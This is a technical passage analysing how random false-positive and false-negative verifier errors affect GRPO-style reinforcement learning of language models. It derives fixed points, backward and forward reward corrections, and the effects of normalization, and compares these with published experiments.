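$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(J\,r^*(y)/\beta\big).$$

Training multiplies the probability of every right response relative to every wrong one by the same factor, $e^{J/\beta}$. The odds of a right answer are therefore the reference model's odds times $e^{J/\beta}$. With a perfect verifier, the factor would be $e^{1/\beta}$.

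Suppose the reference model solves a prompt 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and $\beta=0.25$. A perfect verifier multiplies the odds by $e^4\approx54.6$, for a final accuracy of 0.93. At $J=0.7$ the factor is $e^{2.8}\approx16.4$ and the accuracy is 0.80. At $J=0.3$ the factor is $e^{1.2}\approx3.3$ and the accuracy is 0.45. More training does not raise these accuracies, because the objective is already at its optimum.

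El Mansouri and colleagues work with GRPO, whose standardized advantages depend on the current accuracy. They assume that each iteration solves the penalized problem exactly, always measuring the penalty from the original reference model. Their Theorem 4.2 then amounts to

$$\text{odds}_{k+1}=\text{odds}_{\text{ref}}\cdot\exp\!\Big(\frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma(a_k)}\Big),$$

apart from a tiny constant that they add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. A yes-or-no verdict has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward and weakens the penalty. The same example comes out as follows:

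| Verifier | $J$ | Final accuracy, mean-centred rewards | Final accuracy, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| $\rho_+=0.1$, $\rho_-=0.2$ | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| $\rho_+=0.3$, $\rho_-=0.4$ | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

The corollary needs qualification because its proof treats the fixed point as unique, both with and without errors, but the recursion can have several. Mroueh's *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), from which El Mansouri and colleagues take the clean recursion, notes that fixed points are not unique in general and that perfect accuracy is almost always one of them. The inequality holds between the lowest fixed points of the noisy and clean recursions, and between their highest. It can fail between a high fixed point of the noisy recursion and a low one of the clean recursion.

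As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $e^{J/\beta}$ grows without limit for any positive $J$ and the final accuracy goes to 1, as Rad and colleagues found. With a fixed positive $\beta$, errors lower the final accuracy, as El Mansouri and colleagues found; they note in their conclusion that the suboptimal fixed points arise "under fixed regularization". A designer who knew $J$ could remove this loss of accuracy for mean-centred rewards by using $J\beta$ in place of $\beta$.

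Rad and colleagues reach much the same conclusion when they add the penalty to their equation. The share of wrong answers then settles at an intermediate value, which is below the reference model's share if $J$ is positive, equal to it if $J$ is zero, and above it if $J$ is negative. So with a penalty, errors do change the final accuracy. The penalty also keeps accuracy from falling to zero when $J$ is negative. In the example with mean-centred rewards, $J=-0.1$ lowers accuracy from 20% to 14%.

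Their formula for this balance has a flaw, however. It contains the learning rate $\eta$, although the step size should not affect where the gradient of a fixed objective is zero. The learning rate enters because they combine two kinds of gradient: an ordinary one for the reward, which carries the factor $p^2(1-p)^2$, and a "natural" one for the penalty, which carries only $p(1-p)$ and no $\eta$. With the ordinary gradient for both, the learning rate cancels, and the balance point satisfies

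$$\log\frac{1-p}{p}=\log\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma(p)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's share of wrong answers. This is exactly the fixed point of El Mansouri and colleagues' recursion, so the two papers agree once they treat the penalty alike.

### How much the penalty costs at the usual settings

The value $\beta=0.25$ makes the effect easy to see, but it is far larger than the 0.001 that Cai and colleagues used or the 0.01 that El Mansouri and colleagues used. At $\beta=0.01$, training with a nearly useless verifier ($J=0.1$) still multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. A prompt that the reference model solves 20% of the time would end at 99.98%. The loss is large only on prompts where the reference accuracy is around $e^{-J/\beta}$ (here about 1 in 22,000) or lower, and a group of five or eight responses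 to such a prompt would almost never contain a right answer.

El Mansouri and colleagues conclude from their corollary that the weaker signal prevents recovery of the clean optimum "regardless of training duration". The inequality is correct, but at the $\beta$ they use, the gap is a small fraction of a percentage point on most prompts. In their experiments at $J=0.1$, uncorrected training reduced one small model's accuracy by 26 points. The KL fixed point cannot explain a loss of that size unless the network's shared parameters give the penalty a much larger effect than it has in the theory. Slow learning and noisy updates within a limited run are more likely causes.

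### Small groups, a limited budget and clipping

The factor $\alpha$ is derived using the exact mean and standard deviation of the rewards, but GRPO estimates both from a handful of responses. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the exact expected update for finite groups and correct verdicts. For a group of $K$ responses, $m$ of them correct, this update is $\sqrt{m(K-m)}$ times the average score function of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones.

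The same formula works for noisy verdicts if $m$ counts acceptances and the difference is between accepted and rejected responses. That difference points in the clean direction and is $J\sigma^2/\tilde\sigma^2$ times as long as the clean difference, so the expected update keeps the clean direction in small groups too, and only its length changes. The shrinkage factor is exactly $J$ for groups of two and moves towards $\alpha$ as groups grow. On a prompt with 1% accuracy, with $\rho_+=0.1$ and $\rho_-=0.2$, the factor is 0.62 for groups of eight and 0.23 for very large groups.

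Random variation is a bigger problem for small groups. On that same prompt, 92% of the groups contain no right answer. A perfect verifier rejects all eight responses in such a group, so there is no update. In a more extreme case from *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with clean rewards and an accuracy of 1 in 10,000, about 98.7% of groups of 128 produce no update. False positives can cause an update even when a group has no right answer. With $\rho_+=0.1$, the verifier accepts some but not all responses in 57% of the groups without a right answer, so in just over half of all groups the update pushes towards one set of wrong answers and away from another. These pushes cancel on average, but only over many groups. If the verifier accepts just one of eight responses, that response gets an advantage of 2.65, by the formula $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$ from *Spurious Advantage Hidden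 in GRPO* (2026), where $n^+$ and $n^-$ count accepted and rejected responses. On this prompt, more than nine in ten accepted responses are wrong.

Standardized advantages have the same overall spread whatever the error rates, so the random part of the update stays about the same size while the expected part shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$. Keeping the ratio between them unchanged takes roughly $1/\alpha^2$ times as many responses. For a prompt at 50% accuracy, that is twice as many at $J=0.7$ and eleven times as many with $\rho_+=0.3$ and $\rho_-=0.4$. This ratio probably matters more in practice than the length of the step. Both Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. This undoes part of any uniform shrinkage but doesn't make the update's direction less noisy.

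When training runs for a fixed number of steps, slower learning means lower final accuracy. According to the equation of Rad and colleagues, by the time a clean GRPO run has cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to 1%, a run with $\rho_+=0.1$ and $\rho_-=0.2$ has reached 3.9%. The gap at that point does not show whether the noisy run would have caught up. Rad and colleagues trained for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty and say they are agnostic about where the runs would have ended, so their experiments can test the direction of learning but not where it would eventually lead. At low noise the gap can be too small to see. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, runs with 10% noise stayed within about a point of the clean runs at the same step.

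Rad and colleagues also show that if the steps are small enough, the ratio of new to old probability stays close to 1, so clipping never takes effect and their equation is unchanged up to terms of order $\eta^2$. Clipping therefore doesn't change the effects of errors when steps are small, but it does matter with ordinary step sizes. El Mansouri and colleagues ran 50 uncorrected Dr. GRPO steps with $\rho_+=0.3$ and $\rho_-=0.4$ on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The final accuracy was 41.8% without clipping, 48.5% with PPO-style limits and 34.4% with very tight ones.

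## Correcting the reward or the gradient with known error rates

Under random errors with a positive $J$, the expected update has the right direction but is too small. Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both use the error rates to correct its size. Before the update, their training programs replace each of the verifier's verdicts with a number, $v_1$ for an acceptance and $v_0$ for a rejection.

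### The backward correction

A perfect verifier gives every correct response 1 and every incorrect response 0. With a faulty verifier, the designer can still choose $v_1$ and $v_0$ so that this holds on average. The two conditions, one for correct responses and one for incorrect ones, are

$$(1-\rho_-)\,v_1+\rho_-\,v_0=1,\qquad \rho_+\,v_1+(1-\rho_+)\,v_0=0.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $J(v_1-v_0)=1$, so the gap between the two numbers must be $1/J$. Putting that gap into the second equation gives $v_0=-\rho_+/J$, and therefore $v_1=(1-\rho_+)/J$. Both values fit into one formula, the backward correction:

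$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho_+}{J}.$$

With a false-positive rate of $\rho_+=0.1$ and a false-negative rate of $\rho_-=0.2$, an accepted response receives a corrected reward of $0.9/0.7=1.286$ and a rejected one receives $-0.1/0.7=-0.143$. A correct response averages $0.8\times1.286-0.2\times0.143=1$, and an incorrect one averages $0.1\times1.286-0.9\times0.143=0$.

The proof that the formula is unbiased takes one line, because the expected verdict is $\rho_++J\,r^*$:

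$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid r^*]=\frac{\rho_++J\,r^*-\rho_+}{J}=r^*.$$

Because the flips are independent of the policy's sampling, the corrected reward also gives an unbiased policy gradient: $\mathbb{E}[\hat r\,s(y)]=\mathbb{E}[r^*s(y)]$. Cai and colleagues claim this only when the formula uses the true error rates, and only for the update before normalization, clipping or the KL penalty.

The correction fixes the average reward but not the errors on individual responses. A wrong response that the verifier accepts still receives 1.286, more than the 1 it would receive without the correction. Over the 1,000 responses in the earlier table, 380 accepted and 620 rejected, the corrected rewards add up to $380\times1.286-620\times0.143=400$, which is the number of correct responses.

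### Where the formula comes from

*Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) uses this calculation to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes. If a fraction $t$ of people test positive, the estimated fraction who are ill is $(t-\rho_+)/J$. For the 1,000 responses, the same formula gives an estimated fraction correct of $(0.38-0.1)/0.7=0.4$.

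Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) brought the idea to machine learning in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. They studied classifiers trained on examples whose labels had flipped at random, with a different probability for each class, and gave an unbiased estimator of any loss function. In that setting the correction can change what the classifier learns. Suppose 60% of emails of a certain kind are spam, and the people labelling them miss 30% of the spam but never mislabel legitimate mail. Then only 42% of these emails are labelled spam, and a classifier that predicts the more common label will let them through. The correction recovers the 60% figure, so the classifier predicts spam instead.

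Wang and colleagues credit the two-valued formula to Natarajan and colleagues and extend it to reinforcement learning with any finite number of reward levels. They put the true reward levels in a vector $R$ and the flip probabilities in a matrix $C$, then replace each observed reward with the corresponding entry of $C^{-1}R$. The corrected reward equals the true reward in expectation, provided that $C$ is invertible. For two levels, $C$ is invertible exactly when $J\neq0$, since $J$ is its determinant.

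With three or more reward levels, the correction can change which behaviour earns the highest average reward. Suppose a grader awards 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives perfect solutions 0 60% of the time but makes no other mistakes. A perfect solution then averages 0.4 and a half-right one 0.5, so uncorrected training would favour half-right work. The matrix formula raises the reward for an observed 1 to 2.5, which brings the average for perfect solutions back to 1. Errors cannot reverse the order in this way when verdicts are yes-or-no and $J$ is positive.

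The names "backward" and "forward" come from Patrini and colleagues (2017), who trained image classifiers on noisy labels. Their backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of the noise matrix. Their forward correction instead multiplies the network's predicted probabilities by the noise matrix, so that the network learns to predict the noisy labels while its predictions before this multiplication estimate the clean ones. The forward correction for verifiers also uses no inverse, but it does not multiply any predictions by the noise matrix.

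### The variance grows as $1/J^2$

Dividing by $J$ stretches the corrected rewards, and the stretching also magnifies their random variation. If the verifier accepts a fraction $q=\rho_++Ja$ of the responses to a prompt, where $a$ is the policy's accuracy, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)=\frac{q(1-q)}{J^2}.$$

The table applies this to a prompt that the policy solves half the time. All three noisy verifiers accept 45% of the responses, so their variances differ only because of $J$.

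| $\rho_+$ | $\rho_-$ | $J$ | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.286 | −0.143 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.333 | −1 | 2.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | −4 | 24.75 |

With the last verifier, half of the correct responses receive −4. Their average reward is still 1, but the average over a small group of them could easily be different.

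Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, still converges to the optimal values with corrected rewards. For a version that works in phases, their upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of $1/\det(C)^2$, which is $1/J^2$ for two reward levels. They also show that the variance of the corrected reward is at least that of the true reward and, for rewards between 0 and 1, at most $4/J^2$. For yes-or-no verdicts, this upper bound can be tightened to $1/(4J^2)$, because $q(1-q)$ never exceeds a quarter.

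Dividing every reward by $J$ increases the expected update and its random error by the same factor, so the corrected update is no less reliable than the uncorrected one, despite its higher variance. The verifier's errors had already removed information from the verdicts before the correction.

### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues give two reasons for wanting an alternative. The divisor $J$ can be small, and the backward correction needs both error rates, of which they regard the false-positive rate as often the harder to estimate. Their forward correction chooses the two numbers so that correct responses average zero:

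$$(1-\rho_-)\,v_1+\rho_-\,v_0=0.$$

This fixes the ratio of the two numbers but not their size. The choice $v_1=\rho_-$ and $v_0=\rho_--1$ satisfies the equation, and its gap $v_1-v_0$ is 1. An incorrect response then averages

$$\rho_+\rho_-+(1-\rho_+)(\rho_--1)=\rho_++\rho_--1=-J.$$

To find the expected update, write $w$ for the weight that a response receives. Correct responses contribute nothing on average, and incorrect ones contribute $-J$ times their score function:

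$$\mathbb{E}[w\,s(y)]=-J\,\mathbb{E}[(1-r^*)\,s(y)]=-J\big(\mathbb{E}[s(y)]-\mathbb{E}[r^*s(y)]\big)=J\,\mathbb{E}[r^*s(y)].$$

The last step holds because the score function averages to zero, so the expected update is $J$ times the clean gradient. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, an accepted response receives a reward of 0.2 and a rejected one −0.8. Correct responses average $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$ and incorrect ones $0.1\times0.2-0.9\times0.8=-0.7$. The policy learns by lowering the probability of incorrect responses, which raises the probability of the others.

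The formula never uses $\rho_+$, and Cai and colleagues present this as its main practical advantage. But it does not need $\rho_-$ either. The two weights $\rho_-$ and $\rho_--1$ differ by exactly 1, as do the two verdicts, so

$$w=\tilde r-(1-\rho_-).$$

The forward weight is the raw verdict minus a constant, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the expected update. The expected update is therefore $J$ times the clean gradient for any constant, and a constant of zero is uncorrected training. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, but add that the constant can still matter in practice because it changes the signs and sizes of the coefficients in a clipped update computed from a few samples.

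### Both corrections are a baseline and a scale

The same reasoning covers every choice of $v_1$ and $v_0$. The replaced reward equals $v_0+(v_1-v_0)\,\tilde r$, so if the two numbers are constants, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[v\,s(y)]=J\,(v_1-v_0)\,\mathbb{E}[r^*s(y)].$$

Only the gap between the two numbers affects the average, because their level acts as a baseline and changes only the variance. The next table compares the methods at $\rho_+=0.1$ and $\rho_-=0.2$. For the two methods that use the group, the example is a group of eight responses, two of which the verifier accepted.

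| Method | Baseline subtracted | Then multiplied by | Accepted / rejected | Expected update, as a multiple of the clean gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdict | 0 | 1 | 1 / 0 | $J$ |
| Backward | $\rho_+$ | $1/J$ | 1.286 / −0.143 | 1 |
| Forward | $1-\rho_-$ | 1 | 0.2 / −0.8 | $J$ |
| Group mean (Dr. GRPO) | mean verdict of the group | 1 | 0.75 / −0.25 | $J(1-1/K)$ |
| GRPO | mean verdict of the group | 1 / standard deviation | 1.73 / −0.58 | about $J/\tilde\sigma$ |

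At accuracy $a$, the expected value of the group's mean verdict is $\rho_++Ja$. This equals the backward baseline, $\rho_+$, at accuracy 0 and the forward baseline, $\rho_++J=1-\rho_-$, at accuracy 1. As the policy improves, the group mean therefore moves from the backward baseline toward the forward one, without anyone estimating an error rate.

The baseline $b$ affects how noisy each method is. A language model usually has very many possible responses, each improbable. If their score functions also have similar lengths, the variance of the update is proportional to the average of $(\tilde r-b)^2$. That average equals $q(1-q)+(q-b)^2$, where $q$ is the mean verdict, so it is smallest when $b=q$. The next table gives the average for the two fixed baselines as a multiple of that minimum.

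| Accuracy | Mean verdict | Baseline 0.1 (backward) | Baseline 0.8 (forward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 1.03 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 3.0 | 1.02 |

On hard prompts the forward baseline should therefore need nearly four times as many responses as the group mean for the same precision, while on easy prompts it should need almost no extra responses. This depends on the assumption about score functions. For a policy with only two possible responses, one right and one wrong, the order reverses because the rarer response has the longer score function. Cai and colleagues attribute the stability of the forward correction to its avoiding the division by $J$. But once the step sizes are equal, the division does not affect the noise, and only the baseline can.

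### Why normalization cancels them

Suppose a correction replaces each verdict $\tilde r$ in a group with $c\,\tilde r+d$, using the same $c>0$ and $d$ throughout. When GRPO standardizes the group, subtracting the mean removes $d$, and dividing by the standard deviation, which the correction has also multiplied by $c$, removes $c$. Each response gets the same advantage as it would without the correction.

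In the group with two acceptances out of eight, the backward correction gives two rewards of 1.286 and six of −0.143. Their mean is 0.214 and their standard deviation is 0.619, so the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, the same as in the table. The forward weights 0.2 and −0.8 give the same advantages. The small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero makes a negligible difference.

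El Mansouri et al. and Cai et al. both point out this cancellation. El Mansouri et al. still test GRPO with the backward correction and ordinary standardization, and they take its lower accuracy in some runs as evidence that correcting the mean is not enough. By their own argument, this version is the same algorithm as uncorrected GRPO, so the differences between the two, which are as large as 3.7 percentage points and go in both directions, are most likely chance variation between runs.

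After standardization, only the sign of $c$ affects the advantages. If $J$ is negative, the backward correction reverses the sign of every advantage, so training that would have made the model worse improves it instead. An estimate of $J$ with the wrong sign would therefore be harmful. The implementation of Cai and colleagues prevents this when $J$ is positive by keeping the estimate at or above a small positive number, but it cannot correct for a verifier whose $J$ is negative.

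Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the scale remains. The corrected advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{\tilde r_i-\text{mean}(\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_K)}{J},$$

the uncorrected advantage divided by $J$. Because the KL penalty counts for less when rewards are larger, the correction does the same as leaving the verdicts alone, lowering the penalty weight from $\beta$ to $J\beta$ and multiplying the learning rate by $1/J$. At $\beta=0.01$ and $J=0.7$, it is equivalent to a penalty of 0.007 and a learning rate 43% higher. PPO-style clipping does not break the equivalence, since it limits changes in probability regardless of the size of the advantage. With AdamW, the change in learning rate mostly disappears and the change in the penalty remains.

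Errors in the estimated rates also change only the size of the expected update, provided $J$ and $\hat J$ have the same sign. If the designer uses $\hat\rho_+$ and $\hat\rho_-$, with $\hat J=1-\hat\rho_+-\hat\rho_-$, the expected update is $J/\hat J$ times the clean gradient. More accurate estimates therefore cannot improve its direction. El Mansouri and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their lower bound on the improvement in accuracy (Theorem 5.5), where estimation errors only rescale the divisor.

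### Two ways around the cancellation

Cai and colleagues avoid the cancellation by skipping standardization. They compute a coefficient for each response from the correction and use it in the update in place of the standardized advantage.

For the backward correction, the coefficient is $\hat r_i$ minus the mean corrected reward of the other responses in the group, divided by a scale. They recommend a fixed scale or a slowly moving average, and explicitly not the standard deviation of the current group. Leaving out the response's own reward avoids the small shrinkage by $1-1/K$. Written in terms of verdicts, the coefficient before scaling is

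$$\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{\tilde r_i-\text{mean}(\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_K)}{\hat J}.$$

This is Dr. GRPO's advantage times a constant. Ordinary GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, so comparing it with this method tests the change in normalization along with the correction for error rates. A fair test of the correction would need an uncorrected run that also omits the standard deviation.

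For the forward correction, the coefficient is the weight $\tilde r_i-(1-\hat\rho_-)$. The default is to subtract nothing further, because subtracting the group mean would turn it back into an ordinary centred verdict. Groups with unanimous verdicts therefore produce updates, which they don't in GRPO or Dr. GRPO. If the verifier rejects all eight responses, each receives −0.8 and the policy moves away from all of them. If it accepts all eight, each receives 0.2.

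The forward coefficient also has a scale, which sets the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty. Cai and colleagues suggest three ways to set it. Dividing by $\hat J$ matches the size of the clean gradient but requires both error rates. Dividing by $1-\hat\rho_-$ approximates this well when false positives are rare, as with rule-based checkers. With a divisor of 1, the designer tunes $\beta$ or the learning rate instead.

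El Mansouri and colleagues keep a standard deviation but change which one. GRPO with a perfect verifier would divide by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the true rewards. Nobody observes it, but the corrected rewards contain enough information to estimate it. Their variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)=a(1-a)+\frac{a\,\rho_-(1-\rho_-)+(1-a)\,\rho_+(1-\rho_+)}{J^2}.$$

The first part is the true variance $\sigma^2$, and the second comes from the flips. The accuracy $a$ is unknown, but the mean of the corrected rewards, $\bar r$, is an unbiased estimate of it. The estimator $Z$ (Proposition 5.3) therefore takes the sample variance of the corrected rewards and subtracts the second part, with $\bar r$ in place of $a$:

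$$Z=\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat r)-\frac{\bar r\,\rho_-(1-\rho_-)+(1-\bar r)\,\rho_+(1-\rho_+)}{J^2}.$$

The average of $Z$ is exactly $\sigma^2$, because the sample variance (with divisor $K-1$) is unbiased and the subtracted term is linear in $\bar r$. The algorithm then divides the centred corrected rewards by $\sqrt Z$. In a large group, $Z$ is close to $\sigma^2$ and the update matches that of clean GRPO.

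In a small group, $Z$ can be very inaccurate. The table shows its value for groups of eight with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The last two columns give the gap between the advantages of an accepted and a rejected response, which measures how strongly the update separates them.

| Accepted out of 8 | $Z$ | Gap, ordinary GRPO | Gap, dividing by $\sqrt Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
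| 3 | 0.31 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 7 | −0.09 | 3.0 | depends on the floor |

The variance of a yes-or-no reward must lie between 0 and 0.25, but $Z$ can fall outside this range. El Mansouri and colleagues handle negative values by replacing $Z$ with a small positive number $\epsilon$ whenever $Z < \epsilon$. A tiny $\epsilon$ would make the advantages in such a group very large. These groups can be common. On a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time, the verifier accepts exactly seven of eight responses in 24% of groups.

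Dividing by $\sqrt Z$ also restores the difficulty bias that verifier errors had weakened, which can be harmful on very hard prompts. Suppose the policy is right 1% of the time and the verifier accepts one response in eight. More than nine in ten accepted responses are then wrong, yet the division raises the advantage of each from 2.65 to 4.85. Under a perfect verifier, the large weight would have gone to a rare correct answer. The improvement bound that El Mansouri and colleagues derive for a general divisor $M$ (Theorem 5.2) gives no reason to take this risk, because its penalty term is proportional to the size of $(1-M)/M$ and vanishes when $M=1$, which is Dr. GRPO.

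### When a correction can change the result

If each response gets one verdict, the false-positive and false-negative rates don't vary across prompts, and there is no KL penalty, a correction changes only the size and noise of the update. If any of these conditions fails, the correction can also change the policy that maximizes the training objective.

When training includes a KL penalty, the backward correction restores the balance between reward and penalty that a perfect verifier would give. In the earlier example with $\beta=0.25$, it would raise the final accuracy at $J=0.7$ from 0.80 to 0.93. The two groups' experiments used much smaller penalties, at which the theoretical gain on such a prompt is negligible. The forward correction with a scale of 1 does not change the balance.

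**Error rates that differ between prompts.** In the earlier example of algebra and geometry, uncorrected training favored the worse of two policies because it weights each prompt by its $J(x)$. Dividing each prompt's verdicts by its own $J(x)$ removes these weights, so training favors the better policy. It also reverses the verdicts on prompts where $J(x)$ is negative. However, this correction increases the variance on geometry prompts elevenfold, and the designer needs to know the error rates for each kind of prompt. A single global pair of rates does not help, because it rescales every prompt equally. El Mansouri and colleagues use one global pair in their experiments and leave prompt-specific rates to future work. Ordinary GRPO would cancel even the prompt-specific correction, since each group contains responses to only one prompt.

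**Several verdicts per response.** Cai and colleagues extend both corrections to verifiers that grade each step of a solution, and sum the corrected verdicts. The policy chooses the number of steps, so adding a constant to each verdict can change which policy is best. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.1 and the false-negative rate is 0.2. Without correction, a wrong step earns 0.1 on average, so padding an answer with ten wrong steps earns an extra 1. Under the backward correction, wrong steps average 0, so padding earns nothing. Under the forward correction, right steps average 0 and wrong ones −0.7, so a solution of one right step scores the same on average as a solution of twenty right steps. The two corrections therefore favor different policies, and only the backward one matches a true reward that counts correct steps.

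**Division by response length.** The objective that Cai and colleagues write down averages over the tokens of each response, as the original GRPO does, so it divides each score function by the response's length $|y|$. The divided score function does not average to zero, and the baseline enters the expected update:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(\tilde r-b)\frac{s(y)}{|y|}\Big]=J\,\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{r^*}{|y|}\Big]-(b-\rho_+)\,\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\Big].$$

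With $b=\rho_+$ the second term disappears, and the update favours correct responses, especially short ones. With $b=1-\rho_-$ the two terms combine into $-J\,\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[(1-r^*)/|y|]$, so the policy can improve its score by making wrong answers either rarer or longer. Here the choice of correction changes the direction of the update because of the $1/|y|$ factor, which has nothing to do with the verifier.

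Methods with the same expected update can still perform differently when samples are finite. Two runs with different baselines take different random paths, update differently on unanimous groups and reach the clipping limits on different responses. Under the forward correction, most responses to a hard prompt receive −0.8, so clipping mainly limits how fast the policy can move away from them. Such differences may raise or lower the accuracy reached in a fixed number of steps. They depend on the values used in the update, and a designer could get the same values by choosing a baseline and a scale, without knowing either error rate.

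## Training experiments with random errors at known rates

A researcher can test the theory by treating a checker's verdicts as the truth and flipping some of them at random during training. If the chance of a flip depends only on whether the response was correct, the experiment meets both assumptions of the channel, and the researcher knows the two error rates exactly. The original checker then measures the trained model's accuracy.

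It is straightforward to measure how much the errors hurt training, but harder to isolate the effect of a correction, because both corrections amount to subtracting a baseline from the reward and rescaling it. A corrected run can beat an uncorrected one simply because its baseline or scale suited the training better.

### What the errors cost without a correction

Rad and colleagues used standard GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They had 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems, and used eight responses per prompt, a clipping limit of 0.2 and no KL penalty. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, and they averaged the results of five runs for each pair of error rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

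The last column of the table is a prediction of the expected update for groups of eight, as a fraction of the clean update, on a prompt that the model solves 13% of the time.

| $\rho_+$ | $\rho_-$ | $J$ | Accuracy after training | Change in points | Change as a fraction of the clean run's | Predicted fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
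| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −1.6 | −0.08 |

For the four verifiers with a positive $J$, the calculation predicts the order of the speeds correctly and their sizes roughly, even though it treats every prompt as equally hard. With very large groups, the second and third verifiers would have the same predicted speed, 0.52. But with eight responses per group, the verifier that wrongly rejects 70% of correct answers rejects every response in 73% of groups, and those groups produce no update.

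Small groups also narrow the predicted gap between the two verifiers with $J=0.3$. The verifier that makes only false negatives should move the policy 1.2 times as fast as the one that makes only false positives, compared with 2.3 times for very large groups. The measured difference is 1.4 points, about eight validation problems. Rad and colleagues conclude from this difference that a high false-positive rate is often more damaging than a high false-negative rate, but the calculation supports this only for prompts that the model usually fails.

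At $J=0$, accuracy rose by 0.6 points, or fewer than four problems. At $J=-0.1$, accuracy fell, as the theory requires, but far faster than predicted. The predicted rate of decline is 8% of the clean run's rate of improvement, which would lower accuracy by less than one point in 1,410 steps. Instead, the model ended up solving about one of the 594 problems. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing models write longer responses, which exceed the length limit and automatically receive a reward of 0, lowering the effective $J$ further.

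Shared parameters probably also contribute. A single change, such as breaking the format of the code, can make the answers to all prompts wrong at once, so the small pushes from different prompts add up, whereas no single change makes all answers right. The equation leaves this out because it treats each prompt separately. The experiment supports the sign rule, but the equation badly underestimates how quickly a slightly misleading verifier can ruin a model.

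### Whether more computing closes the gap

Rad and colleagues suggest that additional compute can make up for a noisy verifier. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They injected false positives and false negatives at controlled rates and increased compute by sampling more responses per prompt. The extra responses brought sharply diminishing returns and did not close the gap in validation accuracy between noisy and clean training. They conclude that training compute and verifier quality are not interchangeable.

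This result is evidence against the practical advice, but it does not refute the equation. Sampling more responses per prompt makes each GRPO update less random. It also makes the expected update larger, partly because fewer groups receive identical verdicts, but only up to a limit, which verifier errors lower. Even with very large groups, a run with verifier errors therefore takes smaller expected steps than a run without them, so it remains behind after the same number of steps. Testing whether errors only slow learning would require training both runs until they stopped improving.

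Larger groups can even widen the gap. Suppose the model solves a prompt 75% of the time and the verifier wrongly rejects 30% of correct answers but accepts no wrong ones. The expected update is then 70% of the clean one for groups of two and 61% for very large groups. If the verifier instead accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, the expected update rises with group size, from 70% of the clean one to 80%.

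The same calculation may explain why Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that false negatives reduced accuracy faster than false positives, while Rad and colleagues found the reverse. In the theory of GRPO, which kind of error does more harm changes when the model solves half of its prompts. Rad and colleagues' model solved about 13% of its programming problems, while small models can reach 65% to 75% on GSM8K after clean training. Neither result shows which kind of error is worse in general.

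The effect of the flips also depends on how the experimenter injects them. The calculations so far assume a separate draw for each response, but an experimenter could instead reverse all the verdicts in a group together, with probability $f$. In GRPO, this reverses the sign of every advantage in the group without changing its size, so the expected update is exactly $1-2f$ times the clean one at any accuracy, or 0.8 times when $f=0.1$. Flipping each verdict separately with probability 0.1 also gives $J=0.8$, but on a prompt with 10% accuracy the expected update in a large group is only 0.62 times the clean one. Reversing whole groups therefore does less harm on average, though one group in ten pushes the policy at full strength in the wrong direction.

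A third design, used by Lv and colleagues, flips the verdicts on the same questions every time they appear, so the errors do not average out over training. Results from one design do not carry over to the others, even when the overall share of flipped verdicts is the same.

### Corrected runs with injected errors

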